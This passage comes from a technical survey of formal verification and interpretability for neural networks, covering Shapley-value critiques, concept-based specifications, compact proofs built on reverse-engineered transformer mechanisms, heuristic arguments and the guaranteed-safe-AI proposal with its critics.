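ViTaX lets the listed pixels vary and fixes the rest, nearly the reverse of a sufficient explanation, which fixes the listed pixels and lets the rest vary. Its guarantee doesn't cover a photograph in which the other pixels change too, as they would in fog. The core property also compares only two classes, so the network could still answer with a third, such as "no passing". For an assessor concerned about one catastrophic confusion, it is still a relevant check that takes little computation.

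### The dispute over Shapley values

Researchers have used sufficient explanations to criticize SHAP, the family of attribution methods based on Shapley values. The version they criticize compares average outputs, letting every feature not yet fixed take all its possible values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) showed that, even when computed exactly, the scores can rank a feature that appears in no sufficient explanation above one that appears in at least one.

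Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two yes-or-no inputs. If x1 is 1, the output is 1. If x1 is 0, the output is 1.5 when x2 is 1 and −0.5 when x2 is 0. The input to explain is (1, 1):

```
average output with nothing fixed     0.75
average output with x1 fixed at 1     1
average output with x2 fixed at 1     1.25
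output with both fixed                1

SHAP(x1) = ½ (1 − 0.75)    + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0
SHAP(x2) = ½ (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1)    = 0.25
```

Fixing x1 is enough to determine the output, yet x1 scores 0 and x2 receives all the attribution. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples with continuous functions, so the problem isn't limited to models whose outputs jump between values.

A defender of SHAP can reply that it measures something else. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that a score of 0 for a decisive feature would mislead people however they interpreted it. It adds that early advocates had promised a score of 0 for any feature without influence on the prediction. But x2 does influence the model when x1 is 0, though not when x1 is 1, and the Shapley calculation deliberately averages over both cases. So both calculations are correct, but they measure different things.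 Someone who wants to know whether x2 could have changed this decision needs a sufficient explanation, and x2's score of 0.25 would badly mislead them.

The critics' remedy keeps Shapley's formula but gives a set of features the value 1 if the set is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the example, x1 now scores 1 and x2 scores 0. For the stop-sign photograph, redness and eight-sidedness score ½ each and the background scores 0. These scores no longer show how strongly a feature affects the output, or in which direction.

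Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from the two kinds of score and reported "essentially no correlation", but their results are more mixed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average overlap was 0 for handwritten digits and 0.84 for a small dataset about irises, though a high overlap is easier to reach with few features. For complex models, their program checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so it does not prove the corrected scores for the whole network.

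Verifiers can also bound SHAP scores, which most tools only estimate because an exact score requires an average over all subsets of the features. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) splits the subsets into those with and those without a chosen feature, uses a verifier to bound the scored feature's effect within each group, and keeps splitting until the interval around the score is as narrow as the user wants. This can still take exponential time, but it handles far larger problems than earlier exact methods. The interval is guaranteed to contain the exact score, but that score still depends on how the worth of a set of features is defined. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces much of the disagreement over Shapley scores to this choice. In the example, a verified score for x1 would be exactly 0.

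### Neuron patterns as conditions

All these explanations list parts of the input, and a list of 357 pixels is hard to use in a requirement. A requirement for a car mentions pedestrians, and nobody can define the set of images that contain a pedestrian by giving a range for each pixel. The alternative is to state the condition in terms of what the network has computed.

In 2019 Divya Gopinath and colleagues did this with a tool called Prophecy, whose conditions are patterns of active and inactive neurons. The tool runs the network on many inputs, records which neurons in a layer are active, and trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from this record. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule, which a verifier then tries to prove. The stop-sign network has such a rule:

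> Whenever h1 is inactive, the network does not answer "stop sign".

If h1 is 0, then y = −h2, which can't exceed 0.5, so the rule holds for every possible input. A monitor can check whether h1 is 0 while the system runs, even if nobody knows what h1 represents.

The method is limited because a pattern over hundreds of neurons may cover only a few inputs, and the theorem doesn't show what those inputs have in common. To read the rule as "objects that aren't both red and eight-sided", someone has to describe h1. In the toy network, the description follows from the formula, but in a real network it has to come from the error-prone methods used to describe neurons.

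### Specifications with named concepts

Ravi Mangal and colleagues proposed in 2024 to define concepts using a vision-language model, which represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. The caption "metallic" gives a direction in that space, and the angle between this direction and an image's vector measures how strongly the concept is present. A specification might require "metallic" to be stronger than "furry" whenever a classifier labels an image "truck". Because the classifier represents images in its own space, the researchers train a simple map from its activations into the vision-language model's space. They tried this on an image classifier with ten classes, using OpenAI's CLIP as the vision-language model.

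If the map and the classifier's last layer are both linear, a program can easily check such a specification over a region of activations. But the proof is about directions, and training attaches the words to them. Someone still has to test on labelled images whether the map is accurate and whether the "metallic" direction responds to metal rather than, say, roads. The region is another weak point because it may include activations that no photograph produces and omit some that real photographs do.

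A concept bottleneck model builds named concepts into the network. In the design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, one network estimates a list of concepts that people have labelled, and a second network computes the answer from those estimates alone. The stop-sign network could be the second network, with the first estimating redness, eight-sidedness and brightness from the pixels. Every theorem about the stop-sign network would then be stated in named concepts. A user could also correct a wrong estimate and see the answer change.

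The concept estimates can encode information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the two halves of the model train together, and the first learns to output a redness of 0.93 for stop signs and 0.91 for equally red balloons. The second half can use that difference to tell them apart. "Redness" now encodes shape as well, so a user who corrects a balloon's score from 0.91 to 0.93 changes its classification to stop sign. Several groups reported this kind of leakage in 2021. Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 removes most of the extra information, but the model may lose accuracy if the list of concepts omits something relevant to the task. A theorem proved about the second half still holds mathematically when there is leakage, but its statement in English is false because the concept names no longer describe what the estimates encode.

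### The embedding gap in text

For text, the difference between the proved statement and its English version is called the embedding gap. The verifier works on regions of sentence vectors, or embeddings. Most points in these regions correspond to no sentence, whereas every point in an image region is a valid picture. The embedding also can't be inverted, so nobody can list the sentences that a region does contain.

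*NLP Verification* gives an example of the worse half of the problem, in which a chatbot must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A language model asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If both sentences lie in the region, a successful proof guarantees that the network wrongly classifies the second as asking whether the chatbot is human.

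Making the region smaller keeps out sentences of the wrong kind and makes the proof easier, but a very small region around one sentence may contain no other sentence that a user would type. The researchers measured this trade-off by generating new rephrasings and counting how many fell inside the proved regions. Boxes drawn around several rephrasings of a sentence, and rotated to fit them closely, were easier to prove and contained more unseen sentences than simple balls or cubes. The researchers also used human judges and automatic similarity scores to discard rephrasings that had changed the meaning, and they propose reporting how often sentences of the wrong kind end up in a proved region. These checks reduce and measure the gap, but they are tests on samples.

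### The step that stays empirical

A requirement such as "brake for pedestrians" therefore splits into two claims:

```
1. a pedestrian is ahead              →  the pedestrian feature is active
2. the pedestrian feature is active   →  the network brakes
```

A verifier can prove the second. An exact counterpart in the toy network is that it answers "stop sign" whenever h1 exceeds 0.75, because 2·h1 is then more than 1.5 and h2 is at most 1. This holds for every input, whatever the background.

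The claim that a feature is active on images of pedestrians cannot be proved from the network's weights alone. A proof would also need an exact definition of which images show a pedestrian, and networks are trained for this task because no one has such a definition. Testers therefore have to collect images of pedestrians and count how often the feature is active.

Descriptions of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Huang and colleagues tested had an average precision of 0.64. If the description "pedestrian" had that precision for a feature, the feature would fail to activate for about one pedestrian in three, yet the proof that the car brakes whenever the feature is active would still be valid.

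Even a better feature can be tested on only a finite number of images. If it detects the pedestrian in all 3,000 test images, testers can again claim only that its miss rate is below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence and under the same conditions. Combined with the proof, this puts the same bound on how often the network fails to brake. The proof removes one source of doubt, but the combined guarantee is statistical and no stronger than the test.

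## From a reverse-engineered mechanism to a proof

Ordinary verifiers don't use what a network's neurons represent. Researchers who know how a network computes its answers might prove more with less work, because they can skip calculations that hardly matter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on networks small enough to check completely. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a network's weights carry out.

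### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Each transformer has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions, and no ReLU neurons. On average, the transformers give the correct answer for 99.92% of all inputs.

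To find the mechanism, the researchers split the calculation into three parts. One part determines how much weight each number gets, another determines what a number adds to the score of each possible answer, and the third adds a direct contribution from the last number. The weight depends almost entirely on the size of the number, and grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step:

```
weight of a number t is proportional to e^(1.236·t)

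input (50, 12, 7, 49):   50 gets 77.5%,  49 gets 22.5%,  12 and 7 get almost nothing
```

The second part copies, meaning each number mainly raises its own score as an answer. Copying can fail for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The direct contribution is negligible.

### Proof length and proved accuracy

Each proof combines a general theorem with a calculation. The theorem states that a certain program, C, never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The calculation is a record of running C on one network's weights:

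```
theorem:      for every network M,  C(M) ≤ accuracy of M
calculation:  C(this network) = 0.953
result:       this network answers at least 95.3% of inputs correctly
```

The theorem is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Gross and colleagues devised 102 such programs. These are averages over the 151 networks:

| What the program does | Operations | Proved accuracy |
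|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treats all numbers well below the largest alike | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second program relies on attention producing a weighted average, which can't be worse than the worst item being averaged. If the network is right on (50, 12, 12, 49), (50, 7, 7, 49) and a few similar inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be right on (50, 12, 7, 49). The program also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which weakens the result only slightly because the mechanism barely depends on order.

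The third program can't prove the network right on inputs whose numbers are too close together. In one network the team examined in detail, copying the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of any other. A smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. If that number is only one below the largest, it gets about a third as much weight, so the program can't rule out that the wrong answer wins. If it is three below, it gets about a fortieth as much weight and can contribute only about 1 point, so the program doesn't have to check which answer it favours.

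The second proof needs four million times fewer operations than running every input. It leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. An ordinary test could establish a higher minimum accuracy, though without certainty. If a network made three mistakes on 3,000 random inputs, testers could be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 99.7%. The proof's minimum is certain, and the proof also identifies inputs for which the network's answer is guaranteed to be correct.

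Shorter proofs become more useful as inputs get longer. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The second kind of proof established an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes.

The results also suggest that a better explanation gives a better proof. Some programs replace the attention weights with the pattern "larger numbers get more weight". The same program tended to prove a higher accuracy for networks that fit the pattern more closely.

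### Why unexplained parts add up

A proof must allow for the worst case in anything that hasn't been explained. The proof that the stop-sign network outputs "stop sign" whenever h1 exceeds 0.75 therefore used the worst value of h2, which is 1. If an assessor also knows that the background brightness is at most 0.2, they can limit h2 to 0.2 and prove the same output whenever h1 exceeds 0.35.

Worst-case assumptions cost much more when several unexplained parts feed into each other. In the transformers, the attention weights come from a product of four matrices, or tables of numbers. A few simple patterns account for almost all of the product, and what remains of each matrix looks like random noise. For one network, Gross and colleagues compared several ways to limit how much this noise can change the attention scores within a row:

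| Method | Upper limit on the effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and measure the effect | 1.85 |
| Use the best shortcut found | 5.67 |
| Combine the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Work through the matrices one at a time | 97 |
| Combine the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

Multiplying the matrices gives the true value but requires the computation that a short proof is meant to avoid. When the team replaced the best shortcut with the method that gives 97, which takes less computation, the accuracy they could prove for this network fell from 64% to 29%. The noise mostly cancels, but the researchers have no short argument that it must. They suspect that for many networks there is no such argument that people could understand.

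Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a rule for how errors can accumulate from layer to layer:

```
error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error in this layer
```

Here K is the largest factor by which a layer can enlarge the difference between two activations. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error is about 10 after ten layers and about 10,000 after twenty. The actual error may stay tiny, but a proof can't rely on that without showing why. Interval bounds become loose in deep networks for a similar reason.

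### Modular addition and permutations

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a layer of ReLU neurons. Their networks add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but had not explained how the ReLU layer combines the angles.

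Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. For each of a few frequencies k, the exact area is:

```
∫ ReLU[ cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ) ] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ  =  ⅔ · cos( k(a + b − c) )
(φ runs from −π to π)
```

The result is largest when the candidate answer c equals a + b, so the layer favours the right answer. When the team compared the rectangles with the integral on every input, the error was 3–5%. A proof from the weights alone could guarantee only that the error is below 48–70%, depending on the frequency, because it assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and ignores how the rectangles' errors cancel. The proof therefore confirms the explanation only loosely, and it limits the error of this step, not the share of sums that the network gets right.

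Networks can learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible inputs. Two teams had published incompatible explanations of how such networks work. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to examine this disagreement. They developed a third explanation, which accounts for what both teams had observed, and wrote a program to turn it into a proof.

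The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong one. Because of the symmetry in the explanation, this margin is the same for every input, so one run is enough. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on every input where the margin exceeds this limit.

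The team trained 100 networks. Using the new explanation, they proved that 45 of them were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For about half, the proved minimum accuracy was zero. Many of these networks did not work as the explanation described, which the researchers discovered only because the proof had failed. The proved minimum averaged 91.7% across the networks where they found no such mismatch. With one of the two older explanations, it was zero for all 100 networks.

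The usual test of an explanation, changing a network's activations, had not exposed this weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated the older study's changes on a network for which that study's explanation could not be true, and got results pointing in the same direction. They caution that a proved accuracy of zero doesn't refute an explanation, because someone may have translated a good explanation into a clumsy proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the dispute to argue that researchers need explicit standards for choosing between explanations, and consider compact proofs a promising one. Jaburi worked on both papers, but the case for proofs is convincing here, because a false explanation can pass the activation test but can't produce a successful proof.

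### Attempts on larger models

In all these cases, people had to work out a proof strategy for one task and one type of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines a way to automate this with crosscoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but learn one set of features for many layers. In principle, a program could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes.

The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method gave a meaningful limit on the error within a single layer of neurons, but the limit for the full model was too loose to guarantee anything. A large part of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron, because a ReLU's output for two features together is not the sum of its outputs for each one alone. A penalty during training raised the strongest feature's average share of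 a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. This reduces the error but doesn't stop the limit from becoming too loose across many layers.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) has a more modest goal. Its algorithms look for the circuit behind some behaviour and use a verifier to prove that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a region of inputs. The proof shows that the rest of the network can be ignored in that region, but someone still has to work out what the circuit does.

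Ladner and Althoff retrained a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to tighten their proved limit on its error, and the limit fell by about 90%. Yet they could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features that the feature would stay among the strongest when the wording changed. They attribute this partly to GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording.

They also propose a way to join the proofs for individual layers into one proof. The range of activations a verifier proves for one layer's output has to fit inside the range it assumes for the next layer's input. So far the ranges don't fit. At layer 6, for example, the assumed range is about five times too small. Even a complete chain of proofs would not reveal a dangerous concept if the replacement network has no feature for it.

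### Extracting a program

A different approach is to turn the network into an ordinary program and verify the program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studies small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Its method tries to write the hidden states as whole numbers, records how each new item changes the state, and searches for a short formula that makes the same changes. It produced correct Python programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve.

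A proof about the program applies to the network only if the two always agree. For some recurrent networks this is easy to prove. As an illustration, take a network that reads zeros and ones and tracks whether it has seen an odd number of ones:

```
network:  new s = ReLU(s − b) + ReLU(b − s)      s near 0 means even, near 1 means odd
program:  if b is 1, switch between even and odd
```

A verifier needs four short proofs, one for each combination of state and next bit b. One proves that if s is within 0.1 of 0 and b is 1, the new s is within 0.1 of 1. Since each step leaves s within 0.1 of 0 or 1, as the next step's proof requires, the four proofs cover sequences of every length.

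Developers can also discard the network and use the program instead. To find the largest of four numbers, the program would compare them and always be right. A proof that the program is correct would not apply to the network, which is wrong on about 13,000 inputs, but developers would no longer need the network.

This works only for tasks that a short program can do. A program extracted from a network that recognises pedestrians might be as long and unreadable as the weights. Researchers can still try to describe one component at a time, as *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) does for attention.

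### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, wants to replace worst-case assumptions with reasoned estimates. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in 2022. A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent until someone finds a reason why they aren't, and then revises the estimate. This makes a great difference to unexplained noise. Suppose 10,000 small errors of 0.001 each can push a score up or down:

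```
worst case, all in the same direction:   10,000 × 0.001   = 10
typical size if they are independent:    √10,000 × 0.001  = 0.1
```

A proof has to allow for 10, whereas a heuristic argument would use 0.1.

Such estimates might also help with failures too rare to measure by sampling, because they are calculated from the weights and don't require observing a failure. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC researchers showed in theory and in experiments that such a calculation can be much more efficient than sampling. However, they studied untrained networks with random weights. Training creates the kind of structure that makes independence a bad assumption, so the result is only a first step.

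The evidence is less favourable for trained models. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. Extrapolating from the model's usual internal values worked better than plain sampling, but searching for inputs that produce the rare output worked better still. ARC researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that a calculation based on a network's structure can match or beat any other method of estimation.

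The main objection to heuristic arguments is that they can assume independence where there is none. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same objection to assuming that two programs fail independently. A heuristic argument would estimate how often two networks fail together by multiplying their failure rates, until someone noticed that the networks had learned the same shortcut. New information can't overturn a correct proof. Heuristic estimates are therefore useful for finding likely problems, but an assessor who wants to rely on a low estimated failure rate needs some assurance that nobody has missed an important connection.

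### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a much broader use of proof under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It requires a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proposal allows different degrees of rigour, including limits on the probability of harm instead of absolute guarantees.

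The emergency-braking monitor described earlier is a small example. Its world model is the formula for stopping distance, and its specification is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle in its lane. More capable systems could similarly submit each plan or program with a proof that it is safe, and a simple checker would reject anything without a valid proof. This approach needs no reverse-engineering, but it works only if people can state exactly what makes a plan safe.

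The monitor also illustrates the first criticism, because its world model is wrong on ice and a correct proof doesn't prevent the crash. In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Proving that a newly designed molecule is harmless, for example, would require a reliable model of the human body and accurate measurements of its current state. Dickson also doubted that AI would make such models possible in time to help.

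Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can include uncertainty, or assume weaker brakes than the car has. This answer works well for risks that engineers have thought of, but less well for those they haven't. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, a proof that the system fails less than once in a billion hours in the model can't justify the same confidence about the real world.

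Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Engineers can set limits on distance for a car or voltage for a power grid that capture much of what they want, but nobody has an exact definition of harm for an assistant that advises millions of people. The proposal is therefore most convincing for systems with a narrow task and well-understood physics, and it offers little yet for general-purpose chatbots.

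The third criticism is about scale. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested that AI could extract what networks have learned and rewrite it as programs with proofs. The largest full networks in the compact-proof studies described here have a single layer, so their proposal depends heavily on AI systems finding explanations and proofs that people can't.

### What stronger provers would change

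AI systems have become very good at writing computer-checked proofs in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult undergraduate mathematics contest. Another, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. For 8 dimensions, it built on a plan people had prepared.

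Researchers have begun to use AI tools for proofs about neural networks. Ladner and Althoff, for example, had AI tools formalise the proofs behind their method in Lean. Like the general theorem in a compact proof, the formalisation protects against mistakes in the mathematics, but a verifier still has to calculate the bounds for each network.

Stronger provers could remove much of the human work. A better way of adding up worst cases raised the accuracy that could be proved for finding the largest of four numbers from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations. People invented that method, but an AI system could try thousands of alternatives. It could also look for explanations of the networks that Wu and colleagues failed to understand.

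If the noise in a network's weights has no structure, there may be no short proof, and any proof may require nearly all the calculations it was meant to avoid. In that case, retraining the network, as Ladner and Althoff did with their autoencoder, may help more than a better prover.

Stronger provers also don't settle what to prove. *VALG* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on the theory of machine learning, notes that proof-writing systems generally take the formal statement as given. *AIProver* (2026) translates mathematics from ordinary language into Lean. Lean can certify that the proof is valid and has no gaps, but a separate judge has to check two further requirements, because the formal version is meant to be equivalent to the original text. The judge can compare two precise statements when the original is a mathematical theorem, but a rule like "brake for pedestrians"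 has never had a precise statement to compare against.
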